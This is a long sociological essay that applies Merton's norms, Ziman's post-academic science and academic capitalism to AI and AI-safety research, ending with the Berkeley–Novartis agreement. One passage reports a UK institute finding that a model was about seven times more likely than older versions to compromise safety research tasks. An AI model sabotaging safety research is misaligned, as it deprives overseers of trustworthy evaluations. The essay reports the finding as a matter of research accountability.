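# Academic capitalism, post-academic science and AI research

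## The norms of science and who does AI research today

In the sociology of science, academic capitalism is market-like behavior by universities and their staff in pursuit of outside money. Post-academic science is the physicist John Ziman's name for research that mixes the norms of the university with those of the industrial laboratory. Since the 1990s, sociologists have argued that science in general is moving this way, with results becoming property, sponsors commissioning the work, and universities behaving increasingly like firms. Artificial intelligence is a good field for testing this argument because companies now do or pay for much of the research. Those companies also do a large part of the research into whether AI systems are safe.

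Both ideas measure change against an older picture of science, which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton drew during the Second World War.

### Merton's four norms

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) described what he called the ethos of science, the rules that scientists feel bound by and enforce on one another. Nobody had written these rules down, so Merton inferred them from what scientists praised and what made them indignant. He held that the goal of science as an institution is to extend certified knowledge, and that four norms serve that goal: universalism, communism (later writers prefer "communalism"), disinterestedness and organized skepticism.

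Universalism means that scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it, and that scientific careers are open to anyone with the ability. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry illustrates this norm. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shared the prize with David Baker of the University of Washington, and their corporate employer did not count against them. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, call the moment disorienting for universities.

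In March 2026 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, briefly broke the same norm. Their new handbook ruled out peer review and publication for people representing organizations under US sanctions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). This excluded papers from companies such as Huawei, regardless of quality. Chinese professional bodies called for a boycott, and the organizers reversed the rule within days, though The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) describes longer-lasting fallout. NeurIPS (2026) apologized and explained that the handbook had mistakenly linked to a sanctions tool far broader than the law required. The apology fits Merton's remark that nationalist bias among scientists is a disgrace only by the standard of universalism, so condemning the bias reaffirms the norm.

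Communalism, or openness, makes findings the common property of the scientific community. The discoverer keeps only the recognition, and earns it by publishing. Merton called secrecy the opposite of this norm, and saw that the norm conflicted with patents and with treating technology as private property. Both openness and secrecy are common in AI research. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences, and found that the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. But according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or methods behind its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 when it released them in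 2026.

Disinterestedness is the norm that readers most easily misunderstand. Merton attributed it to "a distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives." He did not claim that scientists are selfless, and he thought the search for a special scientific motive was misdirected. A scientist may want fame, money, or the defeat of a rival, but because fellow experts check the results and punish false claims, it is in the scientist's own interest to follow the norm. Merton also attributed the rarity of fraud to this policing rather than to scientists' character. A company laboratory full of honest people who care about safety can therefore still fail the norm if nobody outside the company's control can check or overrule a result that matters to the business.

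The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, is one example of AI research that keeps the norm. Governments mandated the series, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state that the independent experts had full discretion over the content, so the sponsors could not remove conclusions they disliked. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is the company's own account of what the models can do and how dangerous they are. Anthropic engaged outside testers, whose input contributed to the decision to launch, and this provided some check on the company's interest. But Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and made the decision itself, although it had the most to gain from a launch.

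Organized skepticism requires scientists to suspend judgment on a claim until people free to reject it have examined the evidence. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research center, applied this norm to Anthropic's previous system card. They compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and published their objections. But outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, which depended on internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or versions of the model that the public cannot access.

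Sociologists have long disagreed about the status of Merton's norms. Hillmert (2021), in *The “Normative Structure” of Social Science*, reads them as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model, and doubts that scientists in 1942 fully lived by them. The norms are therefore more useful as a standard for judging research than as a description of how scientists once behaved. Researchers inside companies also use them as a standard. According to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, invoked all four in a quarrel with Elon Musk on Twitter. Hillmert also notes that Merton wrote little about the organizations that stand between the individual scientist and the scientific community, a gap that matters here because AI companies are such organizations.

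### Where AI research appears

AI findings can reach the public by several routes, which differ in how much checking comes first. Many papers first appear as preprints, which researchers post in online repositories before peer review or without it. Journals publish the most AI papers, but much of the field's prestige comes from publishing at a few conferences, where referees choose which papers to accept. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024.

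Companies use these routes and also publish on their own websites, without needing approval from outside referees. Some of this material is blog posts. The most important form for safety is the system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, its risks and the measures taken against them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a typical example, rates all three models in the family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes the safeguards the company added in response.

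System cards can be far more detailed than conference papers. The one for Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from weapons risks to the model's own welfare. Much of the scrutiny comes from volunteers after release. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a long review on the discussion site LessWrong, is one example. Such reviewers may be expert and severe, but they cannot require another experiment.

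### From universities to companies

Until the early 2000s, universities and companies did roughly equal shares of AI research, according to a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Eastwood summarized the paper for MIT's business school in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. The balance shifted toward industry during the 2010s with deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data. Companies already had data from their users, and they could afford the computers. Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone in 2019, the same sum that US government agencies outside the Department of Defense allocated to all academic AI research in 2021. By the time of the *Science* paper, 96% of the largest models in any given year came from industry, and about 70% of people with a doctorate in AI were taking jobs there, up from 20%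 two decades earlier.

Thompson offered a reason why universities and companies did not divide the work of AI research between them. In pharmaceuticals, a university can identify a drug target at reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to a company. Work on a large AI model cannot be split this way because new functions have to be built on top of the whole existing system, which the company owns.

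The latest figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). It uses a list of "notable" models that the research organization Epoch AI selects for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation counts. Companies produced 87 (91.6%) of the 95 such models from 2025. Universities produced one on their own and five jointly with companies, and the other two came from elsewhere. Epoch AI compiles the list by hand and may be more likely to notice models from well-known companies, but that bias would have to be enormous to produce a gap of 87 to 1.

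Disclosure has moved in the opposite direction. In 2020 about as many notable models came with open training code as without it. In 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 and released it as open source for four. For several of the systems that took the most resources to build, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developers no longer disclose:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model;
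- the size of the training dataset;
- how long training took.

In 2025, developers most often released notable models through an interface that lets outsiders send queries and receive answers without access to the model itself.

Universities still write most AI papers, although companies build nearly all of the systems that the most consequential papers are about. Among AI publications from 2024 whose authors' institutions are known, Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% to universities, 12.4% to government institutions and 11.5% to companies. Among the 100 most-cited papers of each year, those from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies may have lost some scientific influence, or they may be publishing less of their best work. Part of the fall may also be due to classification, since Stanford HAI puts papers that companies wrote with universities in a separate category. Google alone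 contributed to seven of the top 100 papers of 2024, one more than the total for industry, so at least one of the seven must also have had authors from outside industry.

### AI safety research and its conflict of interest

AI safety research aims to find, measure and reduce harm from AI systems. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses the term broadly to cover organizational processes and governance standards as well as technical controls. He includes alignment, the technical problem of keeping a highly capable system's objectives and behavior compatible with human values even under the worst conditions. Safety researchers attack models to find their weak points, study the computations inside them, and train them to behave better.

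Four kinds of institution do this work. The safety organizations listed in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) include companies (Anthropic, Google and Meta), university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. The institute tests models and, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), also funds outside research. The groups' work overlaps; METR, for example, tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, which reported the outcome in its system card. The field is small. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

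Researchers in any field may hope for a particular result. A company that announces a faster translation system wants the claim to be true, but customers will soon find out whether it is. A true safety finding, by contrast, can cost the developer money. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to synthesize a known weapon. It limits direct access to vetted users and sells the general public a version that refuses certain tasks. A government's judgment of danger, whatever the evidence behind it, can cost a developer even more. According to Simula, an emergency US export control directive that cited national security led Anthropic to shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every user in the world in 2026.

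The kind of evidence that safety claims need makes the conflict worse. Navaie points out that a safety researcher has to supply evidence of absence, showing that a system will not do something harmful even when someone pushes it to. A test may find no harm because the model is safe or because the test was careless, so the finding that suits the developer is also the easiest to get. Merton saw a related danger in professions that serve lay clients. He argued that when the people who rely on a claim cannot check it, incentives to evade the norms develop, and fellow experts have to enforce them. Customers and legislators who read a system card are in the same position as those clients.

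There is some evidence that the control is weak. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny, he coded it alone, and a paper can hardly cite a replication of a result it is the first to report. But the researchers could have commissioned an audit or an outside attack before they published.

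Commercial interest can favour openness about faults, because a company suffers when its product causes harm and so has a reason to find faults early. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a policy briefing, describes developers as caught between this risk and the pressure to release quickly. Anthropic published an unwelcome result from the UK institute, whose testers found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The Simula researchers complained that the company had placed this result beneath a reassuring headline.

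The question is whether AI safety research can keep the norms of openness, disinterestedness and organized skepticism when companies own the systems under study and employ many of the people who study them. Some of the evidence is theoretical. Ziman described industrial research as proprietary, local, authoritarian, commissioned and expert, and the literature on commercialized universities bears on whether academics are independent enough to act as a check. Publication records and counts of safety papers show what companies release, but not what they hold back. Figures on pay, careers and grants show who depends on whom. Formal models can test whether funding could bias a field even if every researcher in it is honest. Evidence about withheld work comes mainly from leaked or internal documents and from insiders, who have their own interests. Outside bodies that test models or grade companies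 on disclosure come closest to the fellow experts Merton described, and companies' disclosure scores have fallen recently.

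## The theory of post-academic science

John Ziman became professor of theoretical physics at the University of Bristol in 1964 and gave up physics in 1982 to study science as a social institution. In 1995 he told the Royal Society that a new research culture, "postacademic science," was emerging, according to Times Higher Education's *Science 'losing its cutting edge'* (1995). He developed the idea in the article *Post-Academic Science* (1996) and most fully in the book *Real Science* (2000).

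Ziman also wrote a short version for the journal *Science*, *Why must scientists become more ethically sensitive than they used to be?* (1998), which a blog reposted as *A higher degree of ethics in science?* (2010). It begins with two cultures that he remembered from about 1950. University scientists earned personal posts by publishing and chose their own problems, limited mainly by the scrutiny of other specialists. Industrial scientists did not choose their projects and could not publish on their own initiative. Ziman called this division highly schematic and thought the two cultures had since begun to merge, irreversibly, under forces that nobody yet understood well.

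### Why academic science changed

Science cannot grow faster than the economy that pays for it forever, and Ziman thought it had reached the point where it had to slow down. Vara (2006), in *An insider's view on science and society. Re-reading John Ziman*, quotes his diagnosis that science had come up against "limits to growth." Governments expected science to contribute more and more to national prosperity, but could no longer pay for larger teams and better apparatus to pursue every promising idea. Nowotny (2006), in *Real science is excellent science*, writes that funding cuts in Britain that began in the economic difficulties of the 1970s became permanent, and that scientists had to apply for grants elsewhere. Ziman took early retirement from Bristol after watching this happen, and Nowotny suspects that the experience colored his theory.

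Money was only part of the explanation. In *Collectivized science* (1984), a chapter of an earlier book, Ziman argued that the change also resulted naturally from science's own development. Modern apparatus takes many people to build and run, so physicists who had once worked alone came to depend on teams and managers. Vara retells Ziman's comparison of the heads of physics at Bristol who had occupied the same office. In 1954 Nevill Mott had the independence of an 18th-century nobleman, and little had changed when Ziman took over in 1975. Twenty years later their successor John Enderby had to act like a middle manager, reporting to the university's chief executive and competing with other professors for grants. If Ziman was right about the internal causes, more public funding alone would not have preserved Mott's independence.

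Those who paid also wanted something useful in return. *Post-Academic Science* (2009), a blog post with the same title as Ziman's article, quotes his *Real Science* at length on what he called a norm of utility. "Discoveries are evaluated commercially before they have been validated scientifically," he wrote. Funders widened peer review into "merit review," in which non-specialist users of the research also have a say. In Ziman's example, molecular genetics, the findings may help plant breeders, so people came to accept that agrochemical firms and farmers had a right to influence the research, from project design to the interpretation of results.

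Outside funding then changed what scientists competed for. Researchers whose livelihoods depend on the next grant have to propose projects that funders will approve and say in advance what each will achieve. Winning grants becomes an end in itself. Past winners also find it easier to win again, an example of the Matthew effect. Research groups come to resemble small businesses selling their services, and the choice of problems passes from scientists to funders. In his 1995 lecture, Ziman conceded that this might make research "better" and more relevant, but he regretted the loss of wild conjectures that no funder would back, a few of which might have been revolutionary.

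Ziman offered little systematic evidence for this account. Aberdein, in a 2003 review of *Real Science*, pointed out that the book contained no real case studies and rested on Ziman's long experience as a scientist and administrator. Some other scientists found that the account matched their own experience, including the physicist and Nobel laureate Philip W. Anderson. In his review of the book, *Snowballing, but still very much in control* (2000), he wrote that the post-academic mode was firmly in place in his field and that his most creative students were leaving for Wall Street. But this evidence is also based on personal experience, that of another eminent physicist who had known the older system.

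### PLACE and Merton's norms

Ziman added originality to Merton's four norms to form the acronym CUDOS (communalism, universalism, disinterestedness, originality and skepticism). He described industrial research with a contrasting acronym, PLACE (proprietary, local, authoritarian, commissioned and expert). The acronyms are deliberate puns on the rewards for good work, which are kudos for academic scientists and a place in the firm for industrial scientists.

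Proprietary research produces knowledge whose owner need not make it public. This is the plainest conflict with Merton's norms, specifically the norm of communalism. A project can still be partly open, since a company may publish a method but withhold the data others would need to check it.

Ziman called industrial research "local" because it solves particular technical problems and does not aim at general understanding. The acronyms pair "local" with universalism, but the two are poor opposites, because an engineer repairing one product can judge the evidence as impersonally as anyone. Local work conflicts more with Merton's goal of extending certified knowledge, since other scientists may learn nothing from a repair to one product.

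"Authoritarian" means that managers direct the research in a company, whereas Ziman's academics acted as individuals. A manager can therefore override the fellow experts on whom disinterestedness depends. This may be the most important item on Ziman's list for safety research, because the person who decides whether a project continues may also be responsible for the product it could damage.

Industrial research is commissioned, meaning that someone orders it to achieve a practical goal. Commissioning limits the scientist's freedom to choose a problem, which affects both disinterestedness and originality. It does not necessarily corrupt the answers, but a client that gets an honest answer to every question it asks can still mislead the public by avoiding questions whose answers could be damaging.

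Finally, companies employ scientists as expert problem-solvers rather than for their personal creativity. This contrasts with originality, although "expert" is paired with skepticism in the acronyms. None of the five terms for industrial science directly opposes organized skepticism, since a company may test its own claims severely while keeping the evidence from outsiders.

Ziman thought people could usually trust post-academic scientists to tell "nothing but the truth" on subjects they knew, but that employers, clients or patrons often prevented them from telling "the whole truth." The scientists might leave out discoveries or doubts that would have changed the meaning of what they did tell. Checking published statements for errors will not detect these omissions.

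### Why Ziman called it a hybrid

PLACE describes industrial science, which had existed for a long time. In post-academic science, university research takes on some of its habits. Ziman explained in the 1998 essay that he chose the name because the new culture outwardly preserves many academic practices and is still partly based in universities. Professors continue to publish and review one another's papers, but they also take commissions and patent their discoveries. In 1984 he had avoided the philosopher Jerome Ravetz's term "industrialization" because it implied that the industrial mode had become dominant in science. Nowotny adds that Ziman thought the hybrid had grown out of countless improvised solutions to immediate problems.

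Ziman also saw something to welcome in post-academic science. He thought the old division between academic and industrial science had kept ethics out in two ways. Academics pursued objectivity and were supposed to be indifferent to the consequences of their work. Industrial scientists constantly faced ethical dilemmas, but their employers were responsible for resolving them, and a scientist who showed active concern was "just asking for trouble." A person who works in both cultures can use neither excuse. Ziman's example was the scientific entrepreneur, who has no corporate manager to pass the problem up to. Employees of large AI companies do have such managers, so this hopeful part of the argument fits AI startups and academic consultants better than it fits those companies' laboratories.

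In *A social responsible PLACE*, Østerhaug objects that Ziman took Merton's norms out of their historical context. Because Merton was responding to Nazi Germany's use of science, Østerhaug considers the social relations of science central to the norms from the start. But Merton's concern for a free science does not settle Ziman's question of what a scientist should do about an accurate but harmful discovery.

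Ziman did not think money distorted scientific results very much. Anderson quotes his judgment that the direct effects of social interests on knowledge were so weak, and so often canceled each other out, that they "mostly get lost in the noise." He worried more about which questions scientists ask and whose answers governments listen to. But the effects cancel out only if the interests differ. Agrochemical firms may have rivals and critics with money of their own, whereas all developers of large AI models would gain if the public believed such models were safe.

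### Mode 2 and the question of a break

Two years before Ziman's article, six scholars had given a more cheerful account of similar changes. Gibbons, Limoges and colleagues (1994), in *The New Production of Knowledge*, called traditional research within the disciplines "Mode 1" and described a "Mode 2" growing up beside it. They gave the new mode five attributes:

- Context of application: researchers start from a problem that matters to somebody outside their discipline, and negotiate with the interested parties throughout.
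- Transdisciplinarity: the team develops its own framework for the problem, which need not belong to any existing discipline.
- Diversity of sites: universities, companies, government agencies and think tanks form temporary teams that dissolve when the problem is solved.
- Accountability and reflexivity: researchers consider how the work will affect other people while they are still planning it.
- Wider quality control: reviewers ask whether a solution will be competitive, cost-effective and socially acceptable, as well as whether it interests specialists.

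Gibbons and colleagues attributed the change to the success of the universities, which had trained far more researchers than the disciplines could absorb. These graduates took their skills to companies, consultancies and government laboratories. Firms meanwhile wanted more specialist knowledge because their competitors were using it. Cheap travel and telecommunications connected the new research sites. Gibbons and colleagues gave little weight to level funding, which was so important in Ziman's explanation.

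The six said they were not judging whether the trends were good, and held that Mode 2 was adding to Mode 1 rather than replacing it, but their tone was favorable. They associated the new mode with the leaders of each field, called it more socially accountable, and answered fears of weaker quality control by arguing that a wider range of expertise need not produce worse work. In their account, Mode 2 results spread first among the participants, and then mainly as those people move on to new problems, with journals and conferences playing a smaller part. This might suit a firm that hires from its rivals, but it is much less useful to outsiders who want to check a claim.

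Ziman also saw Mode 2 as a hybrid but feared where it would lead. He wrote that it was "clearly an activity where socio-economic power is the final authority." Nowotny, one of the six, rejected this in her essay on him. She and her collaborators had taken it for granted, "perhaps naively," that the core of science would survive, because people judge science by whether it works. But an AI product can work well for years before anyone discovers a rare and dangerous fault, so commercial success is a poor check on safety claims in particular.

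Three of the six later came closer to Ziman's view of secrecy. In *'Mode 2' Revisited* (2003), Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons observed that a university cannot freely publish knowledge it wants to exploit as intellectual property, and that restricting publication makes it harder for others to refute a finding. They also described their books as reflective essays, not empirical studies. They noted that the thesis had been most popular with those who stood to gain from it, such as politicians trying to link science to innovation and researchers in newer universities.

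Critics disputed that any of this was new. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff argued that Mode 2 was the original form of science, older than the research university. Merton had estimated that 40 to 60% of discoveries in the 17th century came from practical problems such as navigation and mining. On their account, Mode 1 was an ideal that scientists built to justify their autonomy. In the late 19th century, American academics feared that the industrialists endowing universities would claim the right to dismiss professors and choose research topics. The physicist Henry Rowland answered with a doctrine of pure research, according to which outside interference would harm science. Merton's norms and Vannevar Bush's 1945 report on government funding later strengthened this ideal.

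In *Re-thinking new knowledge production*, Hessels and van Lente (2008) reviewed the literature and found that Mode 2 identified important trends but had "severe conceptual problems." They recommended investigating its five claims separately, because a field might, for example, become more transdisciplinary without becoming more accountable.

The historical criticism affects Ziman less than it affects a theory of a wholly new kind of science, because he claimed only that academic and industrial research had been institutionally distinct in the first half of the 20th century and that the gap had been closing since. Rowland's doctrine supports his case. If academics built the barrier on purpose to keep their patrons from controlling them, its removal matters whether or not earlier scientists had managed without it. Ziman's starting point fits AI research less well, because companies already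 did about half of the work before deep learning, so the field had no purely academic period to decline from.

### Secrecy among the Moon scientists

Ziman's contrast also depends on academic science having been roughly as Merton described it. In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), Ian Mitroff reported on three and a half years of research on 42 of the most prestigious scientists who studied the lunar rocks. According to AIP's archive record, *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists* (2008), he conducted 271 interviews from just after Apollo 11 to Apollo 16. Mitroff concluded that science has counter-norms as well as norms. Universalism rests on the impersonal character of science, while its counter-norm rests on the personal character. Secrecy is the counter-norm to communalism, and passionate commitment to one's own theory is the counter-norm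 to detachment.

Mitroff saw the counter-norms as more than misbehavior. He thought that they and Merton's norms restrained each other, and that science might never have arisen from Merton's norms alone. A scientist who gives up an idea at the first contrary result may abandon a true one, and a scientist who shares every half-finished finding may lose the credit that makes the work worthwhile. If Mitroff was right, secrecy in an AI laboratory does not by itself show that industrial habits have displaced academic ones.

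A defender of Ziman can reply that the two kinds of secrecy differ in who enforces them and how long they last. A geologist who hides a result from rivals usually wants to publish it first, and so has a reason to disclose it eventually. A company may have no such reason, and it can discipline an employee who discloses the result anyway. Mitroff's sample is also open to question, because his scientists were an elite who worked with rare material from a vast government program, and were already unlike the independent professor Ziman remembered.

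### Freedom in industrial laboratories

In *The Scientific Life* (2008), the historian Steven Shapin challenged the contrast between academic and industrial science. He argued that scientists in industry often had more freedom than sociologists had described, and that academics were not always as free as they liked to believe. On this view, the A in PLACE, which stands for "authoritarian", is an exaggeration, because a firm that wants discoveries has good reason not to dictate to its researchers.

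Ziman had partly conceded the point in *Real Science*, which, according to Anderson, acknowledged that some industries maintained large groups of scientists who behaved just like academics and often exchanged staff with universities. He claimed that these older laboratories were giving way to joint teams of academics and companies, in which the academics often served industrial goals. His theory therefore predicts less freedom in industry as well as in universities, so a few free mid-20th-century laboratories do not refute it.

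Shapin's argument does show that one cannot simply infer researchers' norms from who employs them. A researcher at a company may have more time, better equipment and fewer grant applications to write than a professor. But an employer that grants freedom because it is good for business can withdraw it when business changes. Disinterestedness depends on how much freedom researchers keep when a result threatens the company, and a laboratory may go for years without producing such a result.

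### Extending the norms

*Beyond Scientificity* (Kastenhofer, 2021) proposes that scientists in new settings may adapt Merton's norms, whereas Ziman and his critics tend to treat a departure from them as a loss or a reversal. Kastenhofer did ethnographic work at an institute for technology assessment, which studies the likely effects of technologies and advises on policy. Its researchers work with officials and members of the public as well as with academics, and she found that they shared a distinct ethos. She describes communism and organized skepticism there as "extended," and universalism, disinterestedness and originality as "diffracted." She also adds a norm of extended relevance.

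Kastenhofer therefore disputes the idea, which she attributes to Ziman, that a changed science must have a set of irreconcilable counter-norms. She also argues that people can break a norm, even collectively, without showing that it does not exist, a point that applies to Mitroff's evidence. Colleagues may still disapprove, and the offender may feel guilty. There is reason to suspect that the norm itself has changed only when departures become usual and nobody punishes them.

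In AI safety, a developer that gives a government institute access to an unreleased model without publishing the details might be opening its work to skepticism from new examiners, or it might be using a private arrangement to avoid public criticism. Which of these it is would depend on whether the examiners could publish an unfavorable conclusion. Kastenhofer's institute is an encouraging example, but it advises on technologies and does not sell them, so its researchers may find it easier to adapt the norm of disinterestedness than employees whose shares would lose value after a bad result.

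### The norms scientists endorse and the behavior they see

Melissa Anderson and colleagues measured the gap between norm and practice on a much larger scale in *Normative dissonance in science* (2007). They surveyed 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They asked how far the scientists agreed with Merton's norms, how far they followed the norms themselves, and how far they thought other scientists did, according to *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?*, a summary by BITSS, a group that promotes research transparency.

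Most scientists subscribe to such ideals, but Anderson and colleagues found a substantial gap between them and reported behavior. The gap was widest when respondents described other scientists, whose typical behavior they saw, on average, as closer to the counter-norms than to the norms.

These answers cannot all be accurate. To the extent that the respondents were describing one another, either many of them flattered themselves or many judged their colleagues too harshly. A harsh view can do damage even if it is mistaken, since a scientist who believes that everyone else hides data has less reason to share. The respondents also depended on grants, the condition that Ziman blamed for the decline of the old ethos. But a single survey cannot show whether conduct was better before, and without a comparison group it cannot show that grants were the cause. Kastenhofer points out that respondents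 to surveys of this type may also interpret the short labels for the norms in very different ways.

### Tests for AI research

The theory that post-academic science is a hybrid of academic and industrial science is easy to confirm, because almost any research group mixes the habits of both. To be worth testing, the theory has to predict which habits will spread and where. Hessels and van Lente's advice to test the attributes of Mode 2 separately also applies to PLACE, since AI research could be highly proprietary without being especially local. Given Mitroff's findings, AI research should be compared with how academics actually behave rather than with Merton's ideal. Shapin's argument means that studies also need evidence of how managers use their authority, not only that they have it.

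| Letter | Observation that would support Ziman | Observation that would count against him |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Company researchers share code and data less often than university researchers working on similar problems. | Companies regularly publish full evidence of faults in their own models, even when it could cost them sales. |
| Local | Company safety papers mostly address faults in the employer's own products, using methods that do not transfer. | Outside researchers widely use company safety methods on other developers' models. |
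| Authoritarian | Managers block or soften sound papers because the findings could harm the business. | Researchers publish damaging findings over managers' objections and keep their posts and influence. |
| Commissioned | University groups move toward a company's preferred topics after they begin to take its money. | Groups with company money study the same range of topics, including corporate harms, as similar groups without it. |
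| Expert | Companies promote researchers for solving product problems and give little credit for original work with no product use. | Company researchers spend much of their time on original questions of their own, and win promotion for the results. |

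## The theory of academic capitalism

Ziman wrote mainly about scientists and their culture, and less about universities as organizations that must balance a budget. Sheila Slaughter and Larry Leslie, two American scholars of higher education, examined universities from that angle in *Academic Capitalism* (1997). They studied public research universities in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, and counted both "market" and "market-like" efforts to win outside money as academic capitalism. In their account, professors had become state-subsidized entrepreneurs who competed for this money.

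### Market and market-like behavior

Market behavior is activity for profit. A university may patent a discovery and license it to a company, help a professor start a spin-off company, or take shares in a business that uses its research. Market-like behavior is competition for money without a sale, as when professors apply for grants, bid for contracts or seek donations. A historian with no patents may still spend a month of every year competing for money in these ways.

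Market behavior mainly threatens communalism, whereas market-like behavior gives funders influence over which questions researchers ask, even if the researchers publish all their results. Some studies combine the two. *Constructing an Estimate of Academic Capitalism and Explaining Faculty Differences* (Kniola, 2009) used a national survey of American faculty to build a single scale that covered patents, outside funding and consulting, so two professors with similar scores might be doing very different things.

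### From budget cuts to knowledge as an asset

Like Ziman's account, the theory begins with a loss of income. Mazzolini's *Academic Capitalism*, a review of the book of the same name, summarizes the book's evidence that block grants, which universities could spend as they saw fit, declined dramatically between about 1970 and 1990. Universities raised tuition, and professors looked for outside money, which came with conditions. Organization theorists call the result resource dependence. Whoever supplies something an organization cannot do without gains influence over it, often without giving an order, as when a dean considers a donor's wishes in the hope of a second gift.

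Governments also changed the rules. In the United States, the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 enabled universities to patent the results of federally funded research. Berman argues in *Why Did Universities Start Patenting?* that the Act was the final step in a process the state had been driving for some time. Officials who wanted a looser patent policy had worked for it alongside representatives of small business. If Berman is right, the government helped build the market in academic discoveries rather than simply exposing universities to it.

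Slaughter and Rhoades (2004), in *Academic Capitalism and the New Economy*, describe the new offices and larger managerial staff that linked universities to markets. Rhoades (2014), in *Democracy and Capitalism, Academic Style*, calls the new staff "managerial professionals." They and part-time teachers had become the growing groups in a workforce that full-time faculty had once dominated. Universities placed some of the new offices outside the usual channels of academic decision-making to give managers more flexibility. Professors meanwhile spent less time on university committees, partly because they had come to see that work as unproductive. The people most likely to object to a commercial deal therefore had less chance to hear about it and were less inclined to attend meetings about it.

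Finally, people change how they think about knowledge. CAUT's *Academic Capitalism and the New Economy*, a notice of the 2004 book, describes universities coming to see knowledge more as a commodity than as a public good. Anyone can use a published theorem without leaving less of it for others, whereas a patent earns money because others need permission to use the invention. Rhoades saw this change in patent negotiations, in which professors and administrators argued about the inventor's share and usually left out the public. He also found exceptions. Some professors supported free software, and some union contracts prohibited selling teaching materials outside the university for profit.

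Katz gives a harsher example in *Entrepreneurial Science*. Chemists at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a prostate cancer drug with public funding, and the university sold the patent. When the company that owned the patent went to court in India over a law that would have allowed cheaper generic versions, the university took the company's side in the dispute. Katz concludes that universities are partners in commercialization rather than its victims.

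The theory also covers teaching. *Capitalismo académico en la nueva economía* (Rhoades and Slaughter, 2004) draws on interviews with 135 department heads at eleven American public research universities, and illustrates the point with a change of leadership in one computer science department. The former head believed in basic research and asked what a professor should do if industry did not get the answers it wanted. The university had recruited his successor to strengthen ties with business, and he quickly listed several new centers that did so. He also planned to offer introductory programming across the university, taught by graduate assistants, because the budget now rewarded departments for each student credit hour. Across the sample, heads more often pursued this kind of teaching income than collective schemes to earn money from research.

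Like the critics of Mode 2, Mazzolini objects that Slaughter and Leslie measure these changes against a pure university that never existed. Her own university, for example, began as a land-grant institution for agricultural research. She adds that market forces also operate inside departments, where a literary scholar chooses topics that will get published and lead to tenure. Rhoades and Slaughter concede that universities have long sold coffee mugs and that professors have long worked as consultants, but they argue that universities now depend on selling their central products, research and teaching, as a basic source of income. Because this claim is about degree, comparing earlier and later budgets can test it better than interviews can.

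### The Berkeley–Novartis agreement

In November 1998 the University of California, Berkeley, signed a research agreement with the Swiss company Novartis that became the most famous case in this literature. According to Stanford GSB's case study *Novartis*, Berkeley had launched an auction that April to find a corporate partner in plant genomics. *Institutional and/versus commercial media coverage* (Rudy and Ten Eyck, 2006) reports that Novartis beat four other firms. The company agreed to pay the department of plant and microbial biology $5 million a year for five years. Nearly the whole department took part, whereas companies more often sponsor one professor or project.

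Berkeley kept ownership of the patents, but Novartis received the first right to negotiate licenses on a share of the department's discoveries, roughly in proportion to its share of the research funding. California Healthline's *NOVARTIS* put the share of discoveries at 30% to 40% when the parties signed, and Berkeley officials later described a limit of one third. The right extended to federally funded discoveries unless the funding agency excluded them. Novartis could therefore look over all the inventions and choose the best third. By the provost's figure, which Blumenstyk (2004) reported in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, the company supplied 27% of the department's sponsored research budget.

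The agreement also required researchers to wait 30 days before submitting a paper, while Novartis decided whether it wanted a patent, and the company could extend the delay to 90 days. Professors who wanted to use Novartis's private genomic databases had to sign a confidentiality agreement, according to Times Higher Education's *$25 million way to go*. The money was officially for unrestricted research, but Novartis held two of the five seats on the committee that decided which professors' projects to fund. Berkeley held the other three.

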